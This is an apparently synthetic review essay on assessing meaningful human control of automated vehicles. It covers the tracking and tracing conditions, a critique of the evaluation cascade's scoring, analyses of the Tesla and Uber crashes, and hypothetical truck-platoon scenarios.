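# Qualitative and quantitative assessment of meaningful human control in automated vehicles

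## What meaningful human control asks of an automated vehicle

An automated system is under meaningful human control when its behaviour responds to human reasons and at least one capable, aware person can fairly be held responsible for that behaviour. A vehicle can meet both conditions while driving itself, and having an attentive-looking person behind the wheel does not guarantee that it meets them.

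Researchers assess meaningful human control of automated vehicles in two ways. Some describe the vehicle and the people around it and judge both against stated conditions. Others turn the conditions into equations that a computer can evaluate and maximise. The second method is harder, but its advocates argue that it lets a designer do more. Whether they are right depends a good deal on the conditions, which were first developed for uses far removed from traffic.

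### From weapons to cars

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the political dispute over autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, points to a 2013 text by the campaign group Article 36 as an early source. In 2015, more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter demanding a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The principle was that humans, not computers and their algorithms, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars liked this principle, but few could say what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, complained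 that policy-makers and engineers had no detailed theory from which to derive regulations or design guidelines. The two philosophers supplied one, and took self-driving cars as their first example outside the military.

Meaningful human control requires more than a human presence. Someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on is "in the loop" but controls very little. Someone else may have real power over a machine but lack the alertness or knowledge to use it well.

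Partial driving automation can leave ordinary motorists with power they cannot use. Most systems on sale steer, brake and accelerate by themselves, while the driver must watch the road continuously and remains responsible, according to *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026). People are bad at this kind of watching, and their vigilance drops and their reactions slow. As they feel less like the cause of the car's actions, they also become less ready to accept responsibility for them, but their legal position stays the same. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) cites takeover times of between 2 and 26 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 56 metres in 2 seconds and more than 700 in 26. The paper describes responsibility in such cases as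 nominal, because the driver holds it on paper but it may be unreasonable to expect anyone to fulfil it. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for something they could not control.

Ethicists call the wider problem a responsibility gap, in which something bad happens and nobody can say who was supposed to prevent it or who is morally and legally responsible. Andreas Matthias raised the problem in 2004 for machines that learn, because blame presupposes some ability to predict and control a machine, and learning reduces both. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) work with four such gaps in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*. A gap in culpability means that no one deserves the blame. A gap in moral accountability means that the people inside a system cannot understand its behaviour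 or explain it to one another. A gap in public accountability means that officials, such as those at the authority that approved a car's software, cannot explain its behaviour to the public. A gap in active responsibility opens before any crash, because the people who build or use the car do not see their duties or cannot meet them. A new liability law might close the gap in culpability without closing the other three.

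Some philosophers deny that AI creates new responsibility gaps, or that the gaps matter. Calvert and colleagues mention the possibility that human responsibility is not required, but set it aside because road traffic does not currently work that way. This is more an appeal to present practice than an argument, but it is probably sufficient for someone assessing a car on today's roads.

### Tracking and tracing

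Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew their theory of meaningful human control from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action when the mental process behind it can respond to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from an overwhelming phobia fails the first test, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the process beyond a single mind to include software, sensors and other people, and turned each test into a condition for meaningful human control.

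A system meets the tracking condition when its behaviour demonstrably responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware lie between a person and the effect. Santoni de Sio and colleagues define "moral reasons" broadly, to include all of a person's intentions, goals and plans.

The test is counterfactual, an idea borrowed from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. A system passes if it would have behaved differently had the reasons been different, and would have detected any morally relevant difference in the facts on the road. Good results alone therefore prove little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that reliably separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but did so by detecting snow in the background. Similarly, a car might slow outside a school only because the road surface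 there is rough. It would look considerate to observers, but would stop slowing once the council resurfaced the road.

*A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) gives the example of a driver who has a reason to change lanes smoothly and a system that meets the condition by changing lanes in a way the driver considers smooth. A system failed the condition in a fatal 2016 crash, when a car in autonomous mode hit a large white truck that its software had classified as a piece of sky. The driver had very strong reasons not to hit a truck, but they had no effect on the car's path.

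The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others may legitimately blame them for those effects, given their role. The name comes from an ordinary way of assigning blame. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible action at the moment of a crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving. With automation, we may trace it beyond the driver to an inspector, a programmer or a manager.

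A driver satisfies the condition if they have practised with a lane-keeping system, know that it loses faded road markings, and know that they will be responsible if the car drifts into the next lane. The condition fails when no one person has both kinds of understanding. For example, engineers may know exactly which obstacles the sensors miss and assume that the driver is responsible for handling them, while the driver accepts full liability but believes that the sensors miss nothing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this pattern for programmers and military commanders, and stress that it can arise even if the makers know the machine's limits well and nobody intends to misuse it. George and colleagues cite evaluations of commercial driving systems that found a similar pattern, in which drivers often misjudge how well the system or they themselves can react, and manufacturers distance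 themselves through disclaimers.

A system can meet both the tracking and tracing conditions and still do harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway. The weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly culpable, so the attack counts as controlled. Likewise, a good result on tracking and tracing does not show that a vehicle is safe, and much depends on whose reasons the assessor chose to count.

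### Whose reasons count when a car overtakes

The definition of tracking deliberately leaves that choice open. To structure it, Santoni de Sio and colleagues use a "proximity scale of reasons", which two of them had earlier developed from traffic psychology and the philosophy of action. The scale orders reasons, and the people or institutions that hold them, by their distance from a given behaviour. Proximal reasons are close to the behaviour in time and space and tend to be simple, while distal reasons are further away and more general. On Calvert's reading, distal reasons explain why a system adopts a strategy and proximal reasons explain how it applies one.

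When a car on a two-lane country road comes up behind a tractor and passes it, the driver's intention to pull out now is closest to the manoeuvre. The driver's wish to get past the tractor is a little more distal, or further from the manoeuvre, and the wish to be home by six is more distal again. A designer at the manufacturer comes next, having decided months or years earlier how large a gap in the oncoming traffic the software requires before the car will pull out. The regulator is further away, with a general rule that forbids drivers to cross a solid line. Society is the most distal, with a shared expectation that nobody risks a stranger's life to save two minutes.

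These reasons all apply in the same few seconds and often agree, but they conflict when the driver wants to go and the line is solid. The scale helps an assessor see where the conflict lies, but it has no rule for settling it. Santoni de Sio and colleagues think society should decide which people and reasons are relevant, and that nobody should standardise the choice once and for all. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do suggest that an automated vehicle should always be able to comply with the traffic rules set by the public authority, and sometimes with unwritten conventions among road users, but possibly not with one driver's idiosyncratic reading of them.

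On the tracking view, a regulator who has never touched the car can be one of its controllers, provided that the car's behaviour varies with the regulator's reasons. Engineers ordinarily think of control as how strongly a controller's inputs affect the machine. Changes to the road can also increase the degree of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if the authorities build separate lanes for them.

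### Levels of automation and degrees of control

How much a vehicle relies on its driver depends on its level of automation. The standard scale, SAE J3016 from the engineering body SAE International, runs from 0 to 5. At levels 0 to 2, the human is still driving. A level 2 system handles both steering and speed, but the driver must supervise constantly and remains responsible for manoeuvres such as overtaking. At level 3, the car performs the whole driving task under set conditions, called its operational design domain, and the person in the driver's seat must take over when the system requests it. At level 4, the vehicle needs no driver within its operational design domain, and at level 5 it needs no driver anywhere.

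In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) counted the tasks that each level of automation needs from the driver, leaves to the driver or newly introduces. They found that the critical mismatch between what the job demands and what drivers can supply appears around level 3, in the middle of the scale, where the car does all the driving but a human is still the fallback in an emergency.

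Meaningful human control can stay the same or increase as automation increases. A level 4 shuttle that reliably slows for pedestrians, run by an operator who knows its limits and accepts responsibility for it, could well satisfy both conditions better than a level 2 car with a bored driver.

That comparison only makes sense if control comes in degrees. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven already allowed that an assessor may have to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system must respond, although their phrase "necessary conditions" suggests a yes-or-no test. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say explicitly that control is not binary. A system can become more responsive, and a controller can gain practical skill and theoretical knowledge of the machine. Several people may also hold partial control at once, each meeting the conditions to a different extent. Suryana (2026) writes in a Delft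 doctoral thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, that nobody will ever hear a system described as "fully" under meaningful human control. Suryana treats the idea as a principle to guide design, not an end-state.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues do not specify how much control is enough. They argue that the degree of control that makes someone a suitable target for moral responsibility depends on philosophical, cultural and social questions outside the theory. An assessor can use tracking and tracing to compare two vehicles or find a weak spot, but not to determine whether a vehicle is under enough human control, even if the assessment is quantified.

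### The trade-off as the 2022 paper states it

According to Santoni de Sio and colleagues, a qualitative approach to assessing meaningful human control allows an indicative evaluation of performance, meaning that it can show where control is weak but not how much a given change would help. It requires less mathematics, so researchers can construct it more easily, by describing a system in terms of tracking and tracing. A quantitative approach allows fine-tuning and "a greater degree of design flexibility", but someone must translate meaningful human control from philosophical and behavioural terms into physical control formulations.

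In the tractor example, an indicative evaluation might show that drivers do not understand when the car will not overtake. Fine-tuning would require knowing how much a control score changes when the required gap in oncoming traffic increases from eight seconds to nine. To calculate that change, an engineer must first find or develop a function that gives the degree of control for each gap.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues acknowledge that quantifying meaningful human control takes a lot of work. It first requires a taxonomy of the components of the vehicle, driver, infrastructure and environment, then an account of how those components influence one another, and then equations, with assumptions where evidence is limited. Some links cannot yet be quantified even with assumptions, and they give the example of the changing role of societal values in deciding which risks people will accept. They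 add that the deeper understanding this work requires is equally useful for developing qualitative methods.

The claimed trade-off is plausible, but the paper does not test it, because it never assesses the same vehicle both qualitatively and quantitatively. Its qualitative example applies the evaluation cascade, a scoring table for tracing, to a vehicle that either a human or the automation can drive. Its quantitative example is a set of equations for a highly automated car that learns to overtake a cyclist.

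There is a second problem, and I think it is easy to miss on a first reading.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues credit the qualitative approach with a kind of evaluation and the quantitative approach with a kind of design, so they do not compare the two on the same task. They do not say how well a qualitative description can guide a designer, or how accurate an evaluation based on equations would be.

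### Two distinctions and an unstable pair of labels

Evaluation means examining an existing or proposed system to find where human control falls short, while design means deciding what to build so that it does not. Calvert lists both among the principles for applying meaningful human control, and associates evaluation with looking backward and design with looking forward. Both can be done with qualitative or quantitative methods, and published work on vehicles covers all four combinations.

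*A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* is a qualitative evaluation that compares Tesla users' accounts with the theory. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) addresses qualitative design. It gives engineers four properties to build into a system, including two they can act on without writing equations. One is that a person's responsibility should be commensurate with their ability and authority to control the system. The other is an explicit "moral operational design domain", which sets out where the system ought to operate as well as where it can.

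*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (2025) presents a quantitative evaluation method that expresses reasons such as regulatory compliance as functions and scores a car's possible paths by how well they fit those reasons. The cyclist equations in Calvert and Mecacci's *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving* (2020) serve as quantitative design when the car uses them to improve its own behaviour. Calvert and Mecacci also propose them for evaluation.

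The labels "qualitative" and "quantitative" are used less consistently than this sorting suggests. The cascade, which goes back to *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2019), produces a number. Santoni de Sio and colleagues introduce it as a way to give "some quantitative ground" to an otherwise qualitative assessment, but a few pages later they call its result a qualitative evaluation score. Calvert, a co-author of that paper, describes the same method in 2025 as a quantitative evaluation of tracing. Heikoop and colleagues call their tally of driving tasks a "quantitative framework" in their paper's subtitle.

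These uses are all defensible, since a rating is both a number and somebody's judgement, but the 2022 trade-off depends on whether the cascade counts as quantitative or qualitative. If it is quantitative, a quantitative method does not need a physical control formulation, and much of the claimed drawback disappears. If it is qualitative, a qualitative method can produce scores that a designer may compare across versions of a car.

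A more useful distinction is where the numbers come from. Here, "descriptive evaluation" means judging a system against tracking and tracing in words or on simple rating scales. This includes the cascade, although its result is numerical. "Mathematical formulation" means expressing tracking or tracing as a function of measurable variables such as distance or speed. "Qualitative" and "quantitative" refer to these two approaches, respectively, unless a named author uses them differently. Some studies have elements of both. George and colleagues asked 24 people in a driving simulator to rate their own control and responsibility, which is descriptive, and also measured the forces on the steering wheel to see how the two relate.

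## Rating who can be held responsible: the evaluation cascade

The best-developed tool for descriptive evaluation is the evaluation cascade, which Calvert and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is part of a larger framework in which an assessor divides an automated vehicle and its driver into components and follows the chain of control through them. This produces a list of people, which includes the driver, the engineers who designed the software and perhaps the official who approved the car. The cascade converts what the assessor knows about these people into a score for tracing.

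The method needs no equations or road measurements, so an assessor can apply it to a car that exists only as a specification, and again to the same car after a crash. It can also include people whom models of vehicle motion leave out, such as the official who approves the car. The case for descriptive evaluation depends mostly on whether a method this simple can find the right fault.

### From ratings to a score

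The cascade covers four aspects of control, in a fixed order:

1. Exertion of operational control, meaning the steering, braking and accelerating.
2. Involvement of a human agent.
3. Ability to understand the system and use it.
4. Ability to understand one's own moral responsibility for the system.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe understanding of the system and awareness of responsibility as the explicit conditions for tracing. Operational control and human involvement come before these in the cascade because something must operate a vehicle for it to be under control, and a human must be involved for that control to be human.

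The assessor rates each person on each aspect from 0 to 5, a six-point version of the Likert scales psychologists use to measure how much of something people perceive. Each aspect then gets what Santoni de Sio and colleagues call a critical score. For the first aspect, this is the highest rating anyone received. For each later aspect, it is either the highest rating anyone received on that aspect or the critical score of the aspect above, whichever is lower. The critical score for the last aspect, awareness of responsibility, is the score for the whole system.

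Taking the highest rating makes sense if one person who performs an aspect perfectly is enough to guarantee control in that respect, however badly everyone else does. Taking the minimum makes sense if each aspect depends on those before it, because a strong result in one then cannot make up for a weak result in another. Adding the scores would allow strong results to compensate for weak ones.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues explain the cascade as a chain of what-if questions. Who exerts control, and do they do it by designing, monitoring or driving? Does that person know the system and have the capacity to handle it? Does that person understand that their actions have moral consequences? Described this way, the cascade follows somebody from one question to the next. The arithmetic is simpler, and it does not follow anybody:

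final score = the lowest of the four highest ratings

The order of the aspects makes no difference to this final score. It only affects the intermediate ones.

### A dual-mode vehicle scores 2 out of 5

The worked example is a dual-mode vehicle, which either a human or the automation can drive. It scored 5 for operational control, 4 for human involvement, 2 for understanding and 2 for awareness of responsibility, so its final score was 2 out of 5. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report that it was relatively easy to establish whether anyone exerted operational control, and who. The two scores of 2 reflect whether anyone has a far-reaching understanding of what the system does in practice, and whether anyone recognises themselves as the morally responsible party.

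An assessor who checked only for operation and human involvement would have stopped at ratings of 5 and 4 and passed the vehicle. Under the cascade, the assessor also evaluates the people involved, which requires only a list of agents and some informed judgement.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues report a focus group of 11 Dutch driving examiners that gives some support to the low score on understanding. The examiners thought that the way driver assistance was then reaching the market was improper. They said that nobody is responsible, or feels responsible, for making sure drivers understand what the systems in their cars can do. They disagreed about whether training would help, and some thought drivers could not really learn the monitoring task at all. They asked for systems that are intuitive and easy to use, and that do not make monitoring a key part of driving. The focus group came from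 the same Delft research project as the cascade, so it is not fully independent confirmation, but the examiners were speaking from their own work.

If all four numbers are critical scores, some of the ratings behind them can be calculated. The highest rating must have been 4 for involvement and 2 for understanding. The highest rating for awareness could have been anything from 2 to 5, because the cascade would have cut it to 2 regardless. The case is therefore quite firm evidence of a weakness in understanding, but it leaves open whether awareness is weak too. A manufacturer would want to know that before spending money on warning drivers about their liability.

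The 2 for understanding is also a stronger finding than it looks, because nobody on the list scored higher. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, note that the case assumes an inattentive driver who struggles to retake control. That explains a low rating for the driver, but the highest rating would be 2 only if the engineers also scored 2 or less or were not on the list. Engineers might deserve a 2 if the question is how the car affects real traffic, which they can know poorly even if they know the code well. If they were not on the list, the result is about drivers. The 2022 paper's prose gives the critical scores without the individual ratings, so the 2 is compatible with both explanations, which call for different remedies.

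### Two people with half the qualification each

Taking the highest rating for each aspect creates a more serious problem. In the invented example below, the driver of a car with lane-keeping assistance fully accepts responsibility but knows little about what the system can do. The engineer knows the system thoroughly but assumes that any crash will be the driver's fault.

| Aspect | Driver | Engineer | Highest rating | Critical score |
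|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational control | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Human involvement | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Understanding of the system | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Awareness of responsibility | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The system scores 5 out of 5, but neither person comes close to meeting the tracing condition, which is meant to identify this kind of mismatch.

Taking the highest rating is justified for operational control, because one competent driver at the wheel is enough. It is not justified for understanding and awareness, because the same person must have both, and the highest ratings may belong to different people.

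Santoni de Sio and colleagues say elsewhere in the same paper that one agent must have both understanding and awareness. Three of the cascade's four authors also state this requirement in a study of trucks that drive in convoy, *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2021). But the procedure in the 2022 paper has no step to check that the highest rating for understanding and the highest for awareness belong to the same person. An assessor could add one, since the paper calls the table a compressed version that users can expand and refine.

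The step is easy to add. The assessor takes the lower of each person's ratings for understanding and awareness, then keeps the highest result. In the example, the driver and the engineer each get 1, so the final score falls from 5 to 1. Operational control and human involvement can stay as they are, because under the theory someone who never drives the vehicle can still be responsible.

The engineer and the driver can pool what they know, as a defender of the original rule might point out, but the corrected rule would account for this. If the engineer teaches the driver what the system misses, the driver's rating for understanding goes up, and so does the score. By contrast, the original rule gives the car a 5 even if the two have never communicated.

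This error can only make the score too high. Nobody's weaker rating can be higher than the best rating on either aspect, so the corrected score is always equal to or below the original. A low score from the cascade can therefore be trusted if the ratings are sound, but a high one needs checking person by person. The dual-mode vehicle scored 2, and with the extra step it might have scored 2, 1 or 0.

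Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, analysed three real crashes of partially automated cars and found much the same division as with the invented engineers. They argued that the drivers could be expected to know they might be blamed, but doubted that the drivers could properly judge the system's capabilities or their own ability to react. The manufacturers appeared to know the limits of their systems, having published them, but used disclaimers to protect themselves and showed limited recognition of their own moral responsibility. Calvert and colleagues considered each party separately and concluded that none satisfied the tracing condition.

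The cascade would combine the manufacturers' understanding with the drivers' awareness and give a much better result from the same findings. All four of the cascade's authors also worked on the crash paper, so their written verdict disagrees with their own numerical table. Only the written verdict follows the theory. (The 2022 paper cites the crash paper for the cascade, but the crash paper does not contain it.) The crash analysis also makes the dual-mode score a little puzzling. If designers generally understand their systems, and the assessors had included them, the highest rating for understanding should have been above 2.

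None of this counts against descriptive evaluation as such. The assessor had the right information in both cases and lost it in the arithmetic.

### Who does the rating

Santoni de Sio and colleagues call the ratings subjective and expect mainly policy makers and engineers to use the table. Verhagen and colleagues add that, after the fact, either the people involved or a third party could do the rating. The choice of rater matters most when rating understanding. Drivers who badly misjudge what their car can do will tend to rate their own understanding highly, because they are unaware of their mistake. A manufacturer that rates its own engineers has an obvious interest in the outcome. A third party avoids both problems but must find out what other people understand.

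The list of people needs as much care as the ratings. Because the cascade keeps only the highest rating for each aspect, adding a person can raise the score but never lower it. Rating errors also inflate the score more when the list is longer. Suppose five people all deserve a 2 for understanding, and a rater has a 20% chance of mistakenly giving each of them a 3. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one person gets a 3 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, compared with 20% for a list of one. A large company with many people to list would therefore tend to score higher than a small one, even if their people deserved the same ratings.

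Neither Santoni de Sio and colleagues nor Verhagen and colleagues report having two assessors rate the same system independently, so there is no figure for how well raters agree. Road safety researchers have dealt with a related problem by standardising the rating. *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving* presents a scheme for level 3 cars in which trained raters watch video of a driver taking back control and combine the quality of the steering, speed control, signalling and other behaviour into one overall judgement. The scheme relies on human judgement because single measurements can mislead. In one experiment that the paper cites, drivers who had more time took over later but more smoothly, so their performance looks worse if judged by timing and better if judged by smoothness.

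That is a reasonable argument for ratings over raw measurements, and it applies to the cascade too. But the video raters are trained and see the same evidence, whereas someone rating an engineer's awareness of moral responsibility has no video to watch. To agree, raters would probably need a written description of what counts as a 2 and what counts as a 4, along with a common set of interviews or documents, which would make the cascade more work to apply.

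Verhagen and colleagues asked five experts on meaningful human control (an engineer, a lawyer, a human factors specialist and two computer scientists) about the cascade in a 90-minute online discussion. Most considered it a valuable way to quantify tracing, and none knew of a better one. Some thought it missed parts of tracing and would need tailoring to each context. All five rejected the idea of a pass mark, saying that the ratings are too subjective to support one and that designers should aim for the highest score they can get. One expert objected that a threshold would automate a decision that the cascade should only inform. Because this was a single session with people who had all published on the concept, it is evidence that specialists find the tool sensible, but little evidence that its results are correct.

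The experts also wanted to see every score, whereas earlier applications had relied on the final one. Verhagen and colleagues show why with two imaginary operators of a firefighting robot, which makes routine decisions itself and passes morally sensitive ones to a human. An overloaded operator has critical scores of 3, 3, 0 and 0, and an inexperienced operator has 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded operator looks worse, but the underlying ratings might show that this person lacks only the ability to interact with the robot, while the inexperienced one is weak in interacting with the robot, understanding it and understanding their own responsibility. The overloaded operator's problem could therefore be easier to fix, for instance by making the robot send fewer messages.

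### Replacing some of the judgement with tests

Verhagen and colleagues propose an adapted cascade in which tests supply part of the evidence. The assessor pauses a simulation at random moments and asks the operator what is going on, to rate involvement, and what the robot is doing and why, to rate understanding. The percentage of correct answers is the measure for both. The adapted version also splits the third aspect into understanding the system and interacting with it, and keeps the lower of the two results. The assessor still rates awareness of responsibility mainly through an interview, supplemented by a count of how often outcomes comply with ethical guidelines for firefighting.

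Verhagen and colleagues suggest that the test of interaction would transfer readily to cars. Suppose the lane-keeping system drifts 20 times in a simulator and the driver takes over 14 of those times. The driver's hit rate is 70%. If the driver also takes over 14 times when nothing is wrong, only half of the 28 interventions were necessary, which gives what the paper calls a true discovery rate of 50%.

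Two of the experts thought that only the hit rate, not the true discovery rate, mattered for meaningful human control, because a person who intervenes unnecessarily remains aware and responsible. This seems too generous for drivers, since someone who grabs the wheel at every bend will have a perfect hit rate but may understand nothing about the car. The proposed method uses both rates, which is safer.

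Someone must still decide whether 70% deserves a 3 or a 4, but that judgement is easier to inspect because assessors who disagree can argue about the conversion while sharing the same data. The tests also bring the cascade closer to observing what people do. George and colleagues wrote in 2026 that researchers still lacked methods that directly evaluate whether the interaction between drivers and automation supports meaningful human control. The original cascade, by then seven years old, does not fill that gap, because its ratings record what an assessor believes about a driver.

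The adapted version happens to avoid the problem of combining different people, since it rates a single human operator on involvement, understanding and awareness. But it does not rate the designer, although one of the experts had pointed out that control can be meaningful if either the operator or the designer can influence the situation properly. For a level 4 car without a driver, that would leave out one of the main candidates for responsibility.

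### Why tracing has a table and tracking does not

The cascade does not assess tracking. Santoni de Sio and colleagues use a different tool for that condition, the proximity scale, which gives no scores, because the two conditions involve different uncertainties. Tracing sets explicit requirements for the people in control, who must be cognitively, physically and morally capable of their tasks. How far a particular person meets those requirements is uncertain, and a rating can express that. With tracking, it is first uncertain whose reasons the car should respond to, and a rating scale cannot settle that question.

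Once somebody has chosen the reasons, a table for tracking seems possible in principle, with an assessor listing the reasons and rating how well the car responds to each. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that both conditions suit the same what-if analysis. But keeping the highest rating would give badly wrong results here, because a car that obeyed an impatient driver perfectly and ignored the traffic law would score 5. The evidence would also be harder to collect. An assessor can learn a good deal about an engineer's understanding by talking to the engineer, but finding out whether a car would have behaved differently had the reasons been different requires varying the circumstances and watching the car.

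The omission would matter less if tracking cannot do much to assign responsibility, as the philosopher Veluwenkamp argues in a 2022 paper that Verhagen and colleagues discuss. In Veluwenkamp's view, the reasons that matter for responsibility are facts, and a fact is the same reason for everyone. A cyclist in the lane is the same reason to slow down for the driver, the engineer and the regulator, so the car's slowing down does not show which of them is in control. Veluwenkamp concludes that tracing alone should determine who is responsible. Verhagen and colleagues infer that an assessor might then need to measure only tracing.

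That conclusion concerns responsibility, but meaningful human control also depends on how the car behaves. A chief engineer might know that the company's cars often fail to detect cyclists in heavy rain, accept full moral responsibility for the consequences and put them on sale anyway. The engineer would deserve a 5 for both understanding and awareness, and because both ratings belong to one person, the corrected cascade would give the same result as the original. The cars would still not slow down for cyclists in the rain, and an assessor would have to examine their behaviour on the road to discover this.

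## Descriptive evaluation of real systems: crashes, truck platoons and drivers' accounts

Crashes offer some of the clearest evidence of how well a car responds to human reasons. Calvert and colleagues used official reports and news coverage to judge three crashes against the tracking and tracing conditions. Researchers have since applied the same conditions to truck platoons that were still largely at the planning stage, and to cars whose owners described them in long interviews. All of these studies come from overlapping teams around Delft University of Technology.

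### Three crashes, judged afterwards

One was the fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, misidentified a truck as sky. The car's automatic emergency braking system neither warned the driver nor applied the brakes. In Arizona in March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental self-driving system killed a pedestrian who was crossing the street with a bicycle. In California two months later, another Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car, and the Tesla's driver suffered minor injuries.

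Calvert and colleagues judged that tracking failed in all three crashes. People have moral, social and legal reasons to want a car to brake or swerve before it hits something, and none of these cars did so adequately. Investigators found that the Florida car's system was working as designed, but on the tracking view this is still a failure, of the design rather than of a component.

The paper gives two different explanations for the Arizona crash, and both would count as tracking failures. According to its summary of the official report, the car detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact and determined 1.3 seconds before impact that it needed to brake, but Uber had disabled emergency braking and had not designed the car to alert the operator. Elsewhere, the paper attributes the failure to software that classed the pedestrian as an anomaly and ignored the detection. If that is right,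 the fault lay in perception. If the disabled emergency braking was the cause, the car was responding to the reasons of the people who disabled it, to the pedestrian's detriment. An engineer would fix the two failures differently, and only in the second did people choose the car's behaviour.

The conclusion that neither drivers nor manufacturers met the tracing condition rests less on the crashes themselves than on research showing how poorly people monitor automation. The Uber operator was distracted, but nobody had established the state of either Tesla driver, and Calvert and colleagues did not know how well any of the three understood their car. The research is good evidence about drivers in general, but it cannot show what these drivers knew. The paper also says that vehicle approval authorities may bear responsibility, particularly in Europe, but does not assess any.

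The analysis does reveal a gap in control that a plain account of who was driving would miss. Either the automation or the driver was operating the car at every moment, so operational control was continuous. But the automation could hand over whether or not the driver was ready, and the gap appears only when the assessor asks whether the person receiving control could use it.

Analysing a crash afterwards can establish that a particular car did not respond to a reason that plainly applied, but it reveals less about why and nothing about how often this happens. Calvert and colleagues used police statements from the press because the official report on the California crash was still pending, and the suggested cause, unclear road markings, was unconfirmed. They acknowledge that human drivers in full control might not have prevented the crashes either, so a crash alone does not show that control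 was missing.

They nevertheless extend their conclusion to level 1 to 3 vehicles in general, arguing that these share the same arrangement of driver and machine. The research on monitoring supports this well for level 2 but less well for level 1, where the driver still handles either the steering or the speed and so does more than watch.

### Truck platoons, judged in advance

Assessing a system only after it crashes cannot help prevent the first crash, so researchers tried to find weaknesses in human control of truck platoons earlier. Trucks in a platoon drive close together, which reduces air resistance and saves fuel. The trucks behind receive the leader's speed and acceleration wirelessly and can react almost at once. *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2018) describes a gap of 0.3 seconds, which is less than seven metres at 80 km/h.

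In the fuller study of 2021, Calvert and colleagues compared what each agent in the platoon would have to do with what it could do, beginning with the vehicle's design. A platooning system may not recognise when it has left its operational design domain. If roadworks have removed a short stretch of lane markings, a truck could "flicker" in and out of its domain faster than a driver can respond, and an emergency stop each time would be an overreaction.

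The leading driver has the clearest role but may be responsible for the whole platoon, while automation leaves that driver less and less to do. The following drivers also face fatigue and distraction, and they mostly see the back of another truck. The gaps between trucks are close to or below human reaction time, so these drivers cannot deal with a sudden hazard and must rely on the software and the leader in an emergency. The study also lists external agents who influence routes, speeds and lanes, such as logistics planners, road authorities and traffic control centres, but it includes little on how to assess them.

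Two hypothetical cases test this analysis. In one, three trucks approach roadworks that close their lane. The lead driver expects the truck to change lanes by itself, then begins to doubt that it will and swerves left a few tens of metres before the roadworks. The manoeuvre is too sharp for the following trucks to copy automatically, so the system issues a takeover request. The next driver, travelling at 20 metres per second and 30 metres from the roadworks, has 1.5 seconds to respond. Both following trucks crash into the roadworks.

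Calvert and colleagues found that nobody met the tracing condition. The leader had misjudged what the system would do, the following drivers had no time to act, and the designers had built the system for conditions that no longer applied. They cite a 2019 simulator experiment by Zhang and others, in which 22 professional truck drivers took over control. Drivers who had been monitoring the system took 2 to 3 seconds on average, while the others took more than 5. At the speed in the invented case, even the attentive drivers would have travelled 40 to 60 metres in that time, so the takeover request comes too late even for a conscientious driver. Control was also missing before the swerve, while the journey still looked normal, and crash investigators would have had no occasion to notice it.

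Their verdict on tracking is harder to accept. They conclude that the platoon still responded to the main reasons of the people involved, because the trucks were on their way to their destination and the emergency manoeuvre lay outside their design domain. But the drivers surely had a reason not to hit the roadworks. The crash paper, which shares three authors with the platoon study, counted the Teslas' and the Volvo's failure to avoid an obstacle as a failure of tracking. If leaving the design domain excuses the platoon's failure, it might also excuse that of a Tesla whose sensors could not cope with the light. The conditions alone did not settle whether tracking had failed, and the two papers applied different standards without saying so.

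In the other case, a highly automated platoon of five trucks is heading for a seaport when the leading driver takes an earlier exit to avoid possible road closures. Some of the following drivers notice, grab the wheel and stay on the planned route. The rest follow the leader into a suburb and miss their delivery time. The operations manager blames every driver who arrived late.

Calvert and colleagues disagree with the manager, whose position fits an ordinary view of control because any of the drivers could have steered away and some did. The trucks behind the leader responded to a hand on the wheel, which expresses a proximal reason, but not to the driver's more distal reason of staying on the planned route. To stay on that route, a driver had to notice the deviation and override the truck at very short notice. The leader, by contrast, met both conditions, because the platoon went where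 the leader steered it and the leader could be expected to know that the others would follow.

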